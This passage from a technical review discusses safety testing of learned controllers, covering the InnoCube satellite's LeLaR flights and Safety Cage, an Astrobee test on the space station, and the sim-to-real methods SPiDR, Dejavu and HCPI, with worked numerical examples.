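Before launch, the team found that the wheel-speed readings were unreliable between −350 and 350 rpm, so it trained a network with two parts. One part turned the satellite with the wheels. The other used the magnetorquers to bring the wheels slowly to about 500 rpm in either direction, outside the unreliable range.

The second part needed more than 2,000 seconds (about 33 minutes) to complete its task. At first, operators could run experiments only while the satellite was passing over the ground station, which took at most 12 minutes, so they tested only the wheel part.

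After launch, the team also imposed much tighter limits than the network had trained with.

| Limit | First training | Later flights |
|---|---|---|
| Wheel speed | 16,400 rpm | 1,500 rpm, or 700 for the long axis |
| Change in wheel speed | 336 rpm per second | 100 rpm per second |
| Satellite's turning rate | None | 20°/s on each axis |

For the first manoeuvre, on 30 October 2025, the wheel-speed limits were tighter still, and the software clipped any command that exceeded them. The network had never trained under these conditions, but it brought the satellite within 1° of the target on every axis in 114 seconds and held it there for the remaining 276 seconds of the recorded manoeuvre.

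This first network could still have exceeded 20°/s on a long turn, because its training had not limited the turning rate. The team trained it further on the ground for a billion steps, or about 32 years of simulated flight at one step per second. The simulator now included the new limits, and the reward penalised turning faster than 10°/s, leaving a buffer below the 20°/s limit. Another penalty discouraged abrupt changes in the wheel commands. The team then uploaded the new network as a file. InnoCube can store several files, and operators choose between them by radio command.

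### The Safety Cage

A separate program, the Safety Cage, ran alongside the learned controller and compared the satellite's telemetry with limits set by the operators. If a reading went over its limit, the Cage would switch the controller off and leave the satellite idle. It would not correct the bad command, as many safety filters do, or hand control to another controller. After a set time, the wheels would also lose power, and the satellite would wait for an operator to reset it.

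InnoCube is safe when idle because the solar panels on all its long sides collect enough power even while it tumbles. Spinning too fast is more dangerous because it can strain the flexible antennas, weaken radio contact and reduce solar power. At the permitted 100 rpm per second, a series of bad commands could take the satellite from rest to more than 20°/s around its long axis in about six seconds. An operator on the ground would have little chance of stopping that in time, even during a pass.

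The wheel-speed limit protects the satellite even after a shutdown. Wheels absorb angular momentum from outside disturbances, and a wheel that loses power gives this momentum back to the satellite. A wheel at its limit could add about 12°/s to the satellite's rotation around a short axis or 24°/s around the long one. At the original limit of 16,400 rpm, it could have added about 570°/s around the long axis.

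Later, operators could upload a list of commands and let the satellite carry them out unsupervised. They limited these experiments to 15 minutes, partly for safety and partly to save power.

### Thirteen turns in orbit

In December 2025, the final network controlled the satellite through two sets of manoeuvres, one with seven turns and one with six. Djebko and colleagues counted the satellite as settled once all three axes had stayed within 1° of the target for at least 15 seconds. They also simulated the same turns and flew both sets with the PD controller.

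| | LeLaR in orbit | LeLaR in simulation | PD controller in orbit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven turns, mostly identical: settled | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Time to settle | 44–96 s | 14–38 s | 66–74 s |
| Six different turns: settled | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Time to settle | 52–124 s | 26–96 s | 78 s and 134 s |

Once settled, LeLaR was about as accurate in orbit as in simulation. Its average error on any axis was at most 0.21° in orbit and 0.17° in the simulator. But it took longer to settle in orbit. Six of the seven turns in the first set were the same 120° rotation, which took 36–38 seconds in simulation and 44–96 seconds in orbit.

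The wheels caused at least some of this delay. After power-up, each wheel could take up to about 20 seconds to start responding to commands, and the time varied at random. Near zero speed, the wheels sometimes failed to respond, and their speed readings could jump by more than 150 rpm. In another manoeuvre, on 8 December, one wheel twice failed to respond for several seconds, and the satellite took 132 seconds to settle. The magnetorquer part of the original network would have kept the wheels away from near-zero speeds, but it was not in use. The team deliberately left these faults out of the simulator to see whether the network could cope without having trained on them.

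The PD controller settled in only five of the 13 turns. Djebko and colleagues had to relax the threshold to 1.8° for the first set and 2° for the second before all of its turns counted as settled. This is weak evidence that learning works better than a formula, because engineers had tuned the PD controller by hand for a mission that never needed better than 17° accuracy, whereas LeLaR's reward favoured getting within 1°. The PD controller also moved the satellite more smoothly.

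### What the gyroscopes could not measure

All these accuracy figures are relative. InnoCube has no star tracker, a camera that finds a satellite's orientation from the stars, and its other orientation sensors were not accurate enough. The experiments therefore used only gyroscopes, which measure how fast the satellite is turning, and the software added up their readings to estimate how far it had turned. At the start of most manoeuvres, the software defined the current orientation as a given angle from the target, such as 120°.

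A gyroscope that reads too high or too low by a constant 0.01°/s accumulates an angle error of 1.2° in two minutes. In the vacuum-chamber tests, which included the effects of changing temperature, typical gyroscope errors ranged from about 0.012 to 0.081°/s, depending on the axis. Recalibration in orbit should have reduced them, but nothing on board could confirm by how much.

Djebko and colleagues call their accuracy figures conservative because the figures include sensor noise. That is right for random noise, which makes a steady satellite look unsteady. But a constant gyroscope error makes the pointing look more accurate than it is, because the controller keeps the estimated orientation on target while the real one drifts away. The figures are good evidence that LeLaR can steer by its sensors, but they do not show that InnoCube was pointing within 1° of a real direction in space.

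The number of turns is also small. After the first tests, the University of Würzburg announced in *World Premiere in Space* (2025) that the team had shown AI could be reliably applied in safety-critical space missions. Even if the later 13 turns had been independent trials, 13 consecutive successes would rule out only failure rates above about 30%, at 99% confidence. Ruling out failure rates above 1% at the same confidence would take 459 turns without a failure, or 66 sessions of seven turns each.

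### A flying robot inside the space station

Five months before LeLaR's first manoeuvre, the US Naval Research Laboratory tested a learned controller on Astrobee, a cube-shaped robot about 30 cm across that flies inside the International Space Station. *Crossing the Sim2Real Gap Between Simulation and Ground Testing to Space Deployment* (Stewart, Chapin and colleagues, 2025) describes the training. The network took in Astrobee's position and orientation errors and its speeds, and output the force and torque for the robot's fans to produce.

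Training used 10,000 simulated robots at once and increased the difficulty over 22 levels. At first, the robot had to move to a fixed point half a metre away. Later levels varied the target's position and orientation. They also changed the robot's 9.1 kg mass by up to 1.5 kg, because the team did not know whether Astrobee would carry equipment during the flight.

Without these levels, a policy reached the target in only about 10% of simulated tests. The policy that flew succeeded in 92%, meaning it ended within 10 cm and 20° of the target. With an 8% failure rate, it would have virtually no chance of passing the 459-run test. Another policy, trained with larger changes in mass, succeeded in 95% but ran only in simulation.

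Before the flight, the team tested the policy on an identical robot at NASA's Ames Research Center. The robot floated on air bearings over a granite table two metres across, which let it slide in two directions and rotate around one axis. On a 30 cm move, it drifted sideways and turned slightly, but stayed within the permitted error. It also undocked with and without a robotic arm attached. The table could not reproduce motion in all six degrees of freedom, so the first physical test of the policy under those conditions was on the station.

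The flight, on 27 May 2025, lasted about seven minutes. *Autonomous Planning In-space Assembly Reinforcement-learning free-flYer (APIARY) International Space Station Astrobee Testing* (Chapin, Stewart and colleagues, 2025) lists eight manoeuvres: undocking, two 20° rotations, a half-metre move, two approaches to the dock and two docking attempts. The first docking attempt failed. Astrobee's software detected that the position error had exceeded its limit and switched to the usual controller, which held the robot in place. A human operator then started a second attempt, which succeeded.

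The team could not establish why the first attempt failed, but suspected that Astrobee had misjudged its position. The policy was also less accurate than the usual controller in the team's published comparisons, although it generally stayed within the permitted error. Winget (2025) nevertheless says in the laboratory's own news report, *Reinforcement Learning is Making a Buzz in Space*, that the algorithms "performed flawlessly on their first attempt". The failed docking is arguably the more useful result, because it showed the switch to the usual controller working during a real failure. LeLaR never triggered the Safety Cage, so its flights don't show whether the Cage would work in a real failure.

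The two safeguards also suit different surroundings. InnoCube can tumble harmlessly in empty space, but Astrobee could hit something if it drifted through a space station, so it needs a working controller to take over.

### Limits in place of a certificate

Chapin and colleagues note that engineers can mathematically check conventional spacecraft controllers, which matters because even an ordinary communications satellite costs hundreds of millions of dollars. They say learned controllers still need verifiable safety guarantees. Djebko and colleagues call for formal verification to complement the Safety Cage.

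Verifying LeLaR would be difficult. In the comparison by Akinwande and colleagues, the largest system that any tool proved in closed loop had six state variables and ran for at most 50 steps. InnoCube has at least nine state variables, three each for orientation, turning rate and wheel speed, and some of its turns took more than 100 steps. Reluplex could not check even individual outputs, because it works by splitting each ReLU into two cases, and LeLaR's nodes use a smooth function instead.

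A statistical test in simulation would be much easier. El Hariry, Cini and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies for Underactuated Satellite Attitude Control*, chose this approach for another small satellite, ArgoMoon, because they considered it extremely difficult to prove that a neural controller is stable. They ran each policy through 10,000 simulated manoeuvres and plotted the average and worst error at every step. With all three wheels working, even the worst case came within 0.57° of the target in under 100 seconds. If none of 10,000 runs fails, the failure rate in that simulator is below about 0.05%, at 99% confidence. The team also ran tens of tests on the satellite's real computer, connected to a processor that simulated the satellite's motion. These tests could reveal delays and software faults, but were too few to support such a low failure rate.

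The case for switching on LeLaR's controller rested mainly on what would happen if it failed. If the network had sent the worst possible commands, the wheel limits would have restricted the spin, the Cage would have switched the network off, and InnoCube would have tumbled, still with enough power, until an operator reset it. This reasoning applies to any network, good or bad. Before the flight, the team therefore had a strong argument that the satellite would survive, but much weaker evidence that it would point where it should. By Curcio and colleagues' definition, the team had shown safe deployment for the survival requirement but not for the pointing requirement.

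The argument that the satellite would survive depends partly on its gyroscopes being accurate. The Cage and the network used the same gyroscopes, so if one read too low, both could have missed a dangerous spin. The wheel-speed limit would still have helped, because it used a different sensor.

The idle state must also be safe, and on some satellites it would not be. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (2026) presents a case study of a learned controller that points a satellite's sensor at a target while keeping the Sun out of the sensor's view. If a Safety Cage switched that controller off mid-turn, the satellite could keep rotating and swing the sensor across the Sun.

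The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL, 2026) has since used a learned controller to orient another small satellite while avoiding hazardous conditions. The satellite also carried one system to detect unfamiliar situations and another to intervene near safety limits. Both ran only in shadow mode, so the flight tested their decisions without relying on them for protection.

LeLaR also limited the risk by first flying while in contact with the ground, under the tightest wheel limits, and only later flying unsupervised. An earlier European project, HOPAS, planned an even more limited role for its network, which would only adjust a conventional controller's commands. According to Djebko and colleagues, HOPAS's full learned control loop never got beyond simulation and ground tests.

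The University of Würzburg reported in *One year in space* (2026) that InnoCube was still fully functional in January 2026 and that more attitude experiments were planned. Djebko and colleagues want to test the magnetorquer part of the network next. It needs more than 2,000 seconds, so they will have to extend the 15-minute limit and let a learned controller run longer than in any of their flights so far.

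## Moving a simulator-trained policy to a real system

InnoCube's operators could switch on an uncertified controller because the satellite would have survived the controller's worst commands. Few machines can tolerate such commands, so engineers usually need some other reason to believe that a policy that is safe in simulation will be safe on the real system.

Certificates from simulator tests hold only in the simulator. *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes certificates for a fixed policy on new tasks drawn from the same distribution as the tested ones. It leaves sim-to-real transfer for later work because the real task may come from a different distribution.

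SPiDR makes training more cautious, so that the policy stays safe on any real system close enough to the simulated ones. Dejavu uses data from the real system to estimate a new policy's cost there before the policy takes any action.

### Safe in the simulator, unsafe in reality

*SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a policy that meets its cost limit in simulation but exceeds it in reality. In a version with numbers filled in, a robot makes one choice at the start, between a bold move and a careful one. Either move can take it into a busy lane, where it earns a reward of 1 and incurs a cost of 1 at every later step, or into an empty lane, where both are zero. With a discount factor of 0.99, ending up in the busy lane incurs a total discounted cost of $0.99+0.99^2+\dots=99$. The cost limit is 54.45.

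| Move | Chance of busy lane, simulator | Expected cost, simulator | Chance of busy lane, reality | Expected cost, reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 55% | 54.45 | 60% | 59.40 |
| Careful | 50% | 49.50 | 55% | 54.45 |

The bold move earns more reward than the careful move and just meets the limit in the simulator, so training selects it. On the real system, it exceeds the limit by 9%. The careful move would have met the limit in the simulator and on the real system.

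Domain randomisation cannot fix an error that every randomised simulator shares. Even a wider range of simulators may not help. On a simulated race car, As and colleagues widened the range of throttle settings in training from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9, but the resulting policies still exceeded the limit in a more realistic simulator.

They also prove a bound on how much the cost can rise:

$$C_{\text{real}}(\pi)\;\le\;C_{\text{sim}}(\pi)+\frac{\gamma L}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[D(s,a)\big].$$

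Here $D(s,a)$ is the distance between the simulated and real distributions of the next state, measured by how much probability would have to move, and how far, to turn one into the other. $L$ is the fastest rate at which future cost can change between neighbouring states. The average is over the states and actions that the policy visits in the simulator, with earlier steps weighted more heavily.

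In the example, suppose the lanes are one unit apart. The simulator misplaces 5% of the probability by one unit, so $D=0.05$ at the first step and zero afterwards. The first step has 1% of the total weight, so the weighted average of $D$ is 0.0005. Future cost is 100 in the busy lane and 0 in the empty one, so $L=100$. The extra term is then $9{,}900\times0.0005=4.95$, and the bound for the bold move is $54.45+4.95=59.40$, which equals its real cost. An engineer who added 4.95 to both simulated costs would reject the bold move and accept the careful one.

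The difficulty is that nobody can calculate $D$ or $L$ without data from the real system.

### Charging for disagreement

SPiDR replaces the unknown distance with something engineers can measure in simulation. While the policy trains in one randomised simulator, several others with different parameters predict the next state from the same state and action. SPiDR adds up the variance of their predictions over all the state variables, calls the result $v(s,a)$, and trains on the increased cost

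$$\tilde c(s,a)=c(s,a)+\lambda\,v(s,a).$$

Suppose a car's state is just its sideways speed in metres per second. On a straight, four simulators predict 0, 0, 0.1 and −0.1, with a variance of 0.005. In a hard turn, they predict 0.2, 0.6, 1.0 and 1.4, with a variance of 0.2. If $\lambda=5$, the straight adds 0.025 to the cost and the turn adds 1. The policy can still take the turn, but it has to keep the cost lower elsewhere.

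Nothing else in the training changes, so SPiDR works with standard algorithms for CMDPs. Eight simulators were enough to satisfy the constraint on the three tasks where As and colleagues varied the number, and using up to 32 added little to the training time.

A simpler way to be cautious is to lower the cost limit in simulation. As and colleagues tried simulation limits of 7.5 and 0 for a real race car, and the car exceeded its real limit both times. With a limit of 0, the training algorithm never found a policy that met the constraint even in simulation. A lower limit also applies the same caution everywhere, including on the straights, where the simulator may be accurate.

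### What SPiDR's guarantee assumes

The safety theorem follows from the bound on real cost. If the penalty added to the simulated cost is at least as large as the worst possible gap term in every state, any policy that keeps the penalized cost within the limit in simulation also keeps the real cost within that limit. The theorem assumes that such a policy exists.

However, the theorem concerns the true gap, whereas SPiDR penalises disagreement between simulators. A further result by As and colleagues connects the two with high probability. It assumes that the real system is close to the average of the randomised simulators, that no simulator is far from that average, that the states lie in a bounded region, and that the predictions always have some minimum spread. Because disagreement alone does not cover the whole gap, the result includes an additional term for how far the real system lies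 from the simulators' average, and $\lambda$ has to be large enough to cover that too.

If all the simulators leave out the same effect, such as drag, they may agree closely where they are most wrong, and SPiDR will add only a small penalty there. Tests by As and colleagues included unmodelled effects, for example by using a race-car simulator without tyre forces. The penalty covered the difference between training and test costs on all six simulated tasks, though only just on a walking humanoid.

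Engineers who can collect real data could instead estimate the gap. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) derives a statistical bound on the difference between simulated and real dynamics for each state and input. It bounds each state variable separately and adds up the chances of error. If each of six bounds has at most a 0.5% chance of being wrong, all six hold together with at least 97% confidence. Engineers could use such a bound to check whether the disagreement penalty is large enough. The bound would have to cover the states that the new policy will visit, however, and the existing data may come from other states.

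### SPiDR on a race car and a four-legged robot

As and colleagues trained policies entirely in simulation and ran them on a race car, in a task similar to SOOPER's, and on a four-legged robot, the Unitree Go1. The Go1 had to follow commands to walk and turn, and it incurred a cost whenever a joint came too close to its limit, because the legs can hit each other before a joint reaches its limit.

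Over five trials with the car and ten with the Go1, SPiDR met the cost limit on both machines. Policies trained with ordinary domain randomisation met it in simulation but far exceeded it on the real machines. On the car, SPiDR also earned more reward, because the other policies drove faster and overshot the goal. On the Go1, both methods lost a similar amount of reward when moved from simulation to the real robot.

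With RAMU, an earlier method for coping with uncertain dynamics, the Go1 followed its commands in only about 12% of trials and fell in the rest. It never fell with SPiDR. But RAMU was trained in a single simulator without domain randomisation, which As and colleagues think was the main reason it failed. The two methods performed about equally on four of the simulated tasks.

The guarantee limits the expected cost, which five or ten trials can estimate only roughly. The choice of $\lambda$ also complicates the claim that SPiDR needs no real data, because As and colleagues recommend starting with a large value and lowering it step by step on the real machine until the measured cost is close to the limit. They report results on the car for $\lambda$ values of 65, 60, 55, 45 and 0, and at 45 the car met the limit and still drove well. If the starting value is large enough, the first policy on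 the machine is safe. The safety of later policies depends on engineers stopping in time, since they cannot determine from the theorem how far they can lower $\lambda$.

### Reweighting the incumbent's data

Dejavu, from *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* by Tangri and Calliess, makes no assumption about how accurate the simulator is. It requires an incumbent policy that already runs the real system safely. Engineers train a candidate replacement in simulation, freeze its weights, and use the incumbent's data to estimate its cost on the real system.

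*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) presents HCPI, a method that accepts a new policy only if logged data show, with a chosen confidence, that it performs at least as well as a set baseline. HCPI uses a fifth of the data to find a candidate policy and the rest to test it. It builds on a confidence bound that the three researchers published earlier in *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (2015).

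Both methods rely on importance weighting. If the candidate would choose an action more often than the incumbent does, runs that contain the action count for more. For one step, the weight is

$$\rho(s,a)=\frac{\text{probability that the candidate takes action } a \text{ in state } s}{\text{probability that the incumbent does}}.$$

Dejavu multiplies each cost by the weights of all the actions up to the step where the cost occurs. It leaves out the weights of later actions because those actions cannot have caused the cost.

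Suppose the warehouse drone passes two shelves. At each shelf it flies either close, with a cost of 1, or wide, with a cost of 0. The incumbent policy flies close with probability 0.2 and the candidate policy does so with probability 0.3, so a close pass has weight $0.3/0.2=1.5$ and a wide pass has weight $0.7/0.8=0.875$.

| Incumbent's flight | How often | Actual cost | Weight at first shelf | Weight at second shelf | Reweighted cost |
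|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close, close | 4% | 2 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 3.75 |
| Close, wide | 16% | 1 | 1.5 | 1.3125 | 1.5 |
| Wide, close | 16% | 1 | 0.875 | 1.3125 | 1.3125 |
| Wide, wide | 64% | 0 | 0.875 | 0.7656 | 0 |

The average reweighted cost is $0.04\times3.75+0.16\times1.5+0.16\times1.3125=0.6$. This equals the candidate's true expected cost (0.3 at each of two shelves), although only the incumbent has flown. The incumbent's expected cost is 0.4.

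Over long runs, the products can become very large. If the candidate were 1% more likely than the incumbent to take each action in a 1,000-step run, the final weight would be $1.01^{1000}$, or about 21,000. A few such runs would dominate the average. Dejavu therefore penalises candidates during training for deviating from the incumbent, and caps the running product at about 2.72.

### A test that can stop at any time

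A sample average can fall below the limit by luck, even when the true average is above it. An ordinary statistical test controls the chance of this error if engineers fix the number of runs in advance, but they would rather stop as soon as the evidence is good enough. If they check after every batch and stop at the first good result, the chance of error rises, because each check is another chance to get a lucky sample.

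Tangri and Calliess avoid this problem with a betting argument. Imagine a gambler who starts with 1 unit of money and bets that the candidate's expected cost is below the limit. After rescaling costs to lie between 0 and 1, let $m$ be the limit and $Y$ the reweighted cost of the next run. With stake $\lambda$ (unrelated to SPiDR's $\lambda$), the gambler's money is multiplied by

$$1+\lambda\,(m-Y).$$

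If the candidate's expected cost is at or above the limit, the bets are fair or unfavourable, so the gambler cannot expect to gain. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the gambler's money ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is then at most $\alpha$. Because this bound covers the whole sequence of bets, engineers can check after every batch and accept the candidate once the money reaches $1/\alpha$.

For example, let $m=0.5$, $\lambda=1$ and $\alpha=3.75\%$, so the target is 26.7. If every run has a reweighted cost of 0.2, each run multiplies the money by 1.3, and the candidate passes after 13 runs, when the money reaches 30.3. A single run with a cost of 0.9 would multiply the money by 0.6, so the candidate would need more runs to pass.

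Dejavu also stops a test early if the candidate seems unlikely to pass within the data allowance. This can reject a good candidate, but it cannot cause a bad one to be accepted.

### An error budget for endless updates

HCPI's guarantee covers one test at a time. As with SMC-ES, the chances of error add up over repeated tests, and a company that keeps improving its policy may never stop testing. The original paper stated that the chance of accepting a bad policy over any number of tests was at most twice the chance for one test. *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected this bound to the number of tests times the chance for one test. At 7.5% per test, the corrected bound exceeds 100% at the fourteenth test and is uninformative from then on.

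Tangri and Calliess instead fix one budget for the system's whole lifetime, 7.5% in their experiments, and spend it in shrinking amounts:

$$\alpha_k=\frac{\alpha}{(k+1)(k+2)},\qquad k=0,1,2,\dots$$

This gives 0.0375, 0.0125, 0.00625 and so on. Each fraction equals $\frac{1}{k+1}-\frac{1}{k+2}$, so everything in the sum cancels except the first term, and the total never exceeds $\alpha$.

The drawback is that later tests require ever stronger evidence. Dejavu reduces this problem by passing a candidate's share of the error budget to the next test when the candidate passes. This is valid because the guarantee concerns whether any unsafe policy is ever deployed. If the accepted candidate was safe, its test used none of the allowed error. If it was unsafe, the guarantee has already failed, and later tests cannot make it fail again. Dejavu also reserves part of each new share for testing another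 candidate against the incumbent if the current one fails.

| Test | Basic schedule | Dejavu, if every candidate passes | Dejavu, if every candidate fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.75% | 1.88% | 1.88% |
| 2 | 1.25% | 2.71% | 0.94% |
| 3 | 0.63% | 3.18% | 0.31% |
| 4 | 0.38% | 3.48% | 0.16% |

On an unbroken run of successes, the share levels off at about 4.8% instead of shrinking towards zero.

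Dejavu also reuses data by testing the next candidate on the same log after a refusal, collecting more only if necessary. But this log must not have influenced the candidate. For example, if engineers learn from the log that the real motors are stronger than the simulated ones, they cannot correct the simulator and then test the next candidate on the same log. They may use logs from earlier incumbents. Thomas and colleagues had used a looser version of HCPI that reused test data even after the data had affected which policy ran next. They expected the resulting error to be small, but their strict guarantee held only until the first policy change.

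### Four methods on three benchmarks

Tangri and Calliess compared Dejavu with SPiDR, HCPI and CPO, which overshot its limit for a third of its training on Safety Gym. They used three tasks: a running robot with a speed limit, a robot that has to reach goals among 16 hazard zones, and a walk across a four-by-four grid with icy tiles. In each task, a simulator stood in for the real system, and the methods trained in a second simulator that was deliberately too optimistic. For instance, the "real" robots had motors 10–30% stronger than those in the training simulator, and the goal-seeking robot's motors also responded one step late. All the methods started from the same safe policy, and each ran with 20 random seeds.

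| Method | Source of new policies | "Real" steps used on the three tasks (millions) | Kept to the cost limit | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dejavu | Simulator, then a test on the incumbent's data | 9.6, 8.7, 0.8 | Yes, within its error budget | Highest of the safe methods |
| SPiDR | Cautious simulator, no test | 0 | Yes | Below Dejavu |
| HCPI | Real data, then a test | 9.9, 9.9, 1.0 | Yes | Hardly improved |
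| CPO | Learning on the "real" system | 10, 10, 1 | Often exceeded it | Highest |

SPiDR's figure of zero excludes the data used to tune it. Tangri and Calliess chose its $\lambda$ by trying four or five values per task, each on three of the "real" systems. They chose Dejavu's equivalent settings on a separate benchmark and kept them the same for all three tasks. HCPI had no simulator and took only one small learning step before each test, so its poor result reflects the lack of a simulator as much as any weakness in its test.

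Twenty seeds are also too few to confirm Dejavu's guarantee that the chance of ever running an unsafe policy is at most 10% (7.5% for the tests and 2.5% for the starting policy). Even 20 lifetimes without a violation would rule out only rates above about 21%, at 99% confidence, so support for the 10% figure has to come from the proof and its assumptions.

The experiments violated one of those assumptions, so strictly speaking, the theorem does not cover them. The proof requires that the cap on the weights never takes effect, because capping can make the estimated cost of a dangerous candidate too low. Without capping, the weights average exactly 1, but the measured averages were 0.80 on the running task, 0.92 among the hazards and 0.98 on the ice. If the average were 0.80 at every step, the estimate could be too low by as much as 20, on a task with a cost limit of 5. The real error was probably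 much smaller, since capping mostly affects late steps, which discounting makes less important.

### What the real system must provide

Dejavu can evaluate only actions that the incumbent sometimes takes. If the incumbent never flies close to a shelf, Dejavu cannot use its data to estimate the consequences of doing so. This rules out many of the controllers engineers most want to replace. The Sequence of Operations, for example, always used the same settings in the same conditions, so BCOOLER's engineers would have had no data on other settings to reweight. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) discusses a related failure. If the candidate always takes the same action in a given state, the weight drops to zero as soon as the incumbent takes a different one. Reweighting also fails if the probabilities of the logged actions are unknown, as with a human pilot.

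Even with some overlap, the weights vary widely when the candidate differs much from the incumbent. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) found that plain importance weighting could not accept such candidates on a simple driving task, and that using a model's predictions to cancel part of the variation gave much larger improvements. Tangri and Calliess decided against this correction because it triples the range of values a run can produce, and their test needs more data when the range is wider.

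The method already needs a lot of data. On the running task, a capped run can have a reweighted cost of up to 272, while the limit is 5, so each run changes the gambler's money only slightly. I estimate from the paper's formulas that a candidate with zero cost would need about 427 runs of 1,000 steps to pass the first test.

A candidate with an expected cost of 4 would need at least 2,100 runs on average, about twice the limit for one test. *Bootstrapping with Models* describes exact tests of this family as unusable in robotics for the same reason.

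The warehouse drone takes ten steps a second, so 10 million steps would take nearly 12 days of continuous flight, which a fleet could manage. The same number of steps would take 95 years at BCOOLER's rate of one decision every five minutes. Even the 800,000 steps for the ice grid would take more than seven years at that rate.

The real system must also stay the same while the data accumulate. Tangri and Calliess assume fixed dynamics and independent runs that each start fresh, and they list continuous operation without resets as future work. A cooling plant runs without resets, its equipment wears, and data logged in winter are of little use for predicting its behavior in August.

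Finally, the guarantee limits only the expected discounted cost, so it can permit many violations late in a run. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a limit of 5, the running robot could obey the speed limit for the first 299 steps of a 1,000-step run, break it at the other 701, and still count as safe. For a machine that could injure someone late in a run, engineers would need to use a different cost or add a safety filter.

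### When deployment becomes part of learning

Because a candidate must resemble the incumbent, a large improvement usually takes several deployments. Suppose each flight involves one choice, and the incumbent takes a fast route 5% of the time. A candidate that takes it 80% of the time gives those flights a weight of 16, far above Dejavu's cap of 2.72. Engineers could instead deploy four policies in turn, which take the route 10%, 20%, 40% and 80% of the time. Each step needs a weight of only 2, because each new incumbent supplies more data on the fast route than the last.

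Like BCOOLER's daily policies, the intermediate policies run the real system and gather data for their successors, so this is exploration even though all training happens in a simulator. Dejavu's theorem bounds the probability that any policy in the series $\pi_0,\pi_1,\pi_2,\dots$ exceeds the cost limit, which is a probabilistic form of Xu and colleagues' definition of safe exploration. It also provides evidence about each policy before that policy runs, as Curcio and colleagues require for safe deployment. Their claim that simulation shifts the burden to the finished policy assumes that such a policy exists, but with continual updates there may never be one.

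SPiDR leads to a milder version of the same situation when engineers lower $\lambda$ on the real machine, since each new value requires a new policy, which then has to run on the machine for the first time. *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (Han and Feng, 2026) goes further and lets the controller adjust while it runs. The policy trains in many simulated environments and learns to infer from a few observations which kind of environment it is in. On the real system it starts cautiously and takes more risk as that estimate improves. Han and Feng argue that methods which fix the policy beforehand either perform worse than necessary or remain unsafe when the real system does something that no simulator modelled.

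Dejavu's guarantee needs a safe starting policy, so it does not cover the first deployment. Where a task's design did not provide such a policy, Tangri and Calliess verified one by running it on the "real" system, for 256 runs on two of the tasks. On a physical machine, those runs would be risky. SPiDR could supply the starting policy, as it did for SOOPER's learning on the race track, and could also propose the later candidates. The first deployment would then depend on SPiDR's assumptions about the simulators, and each later replacement would depend on Dejavu's assumptions about the data.
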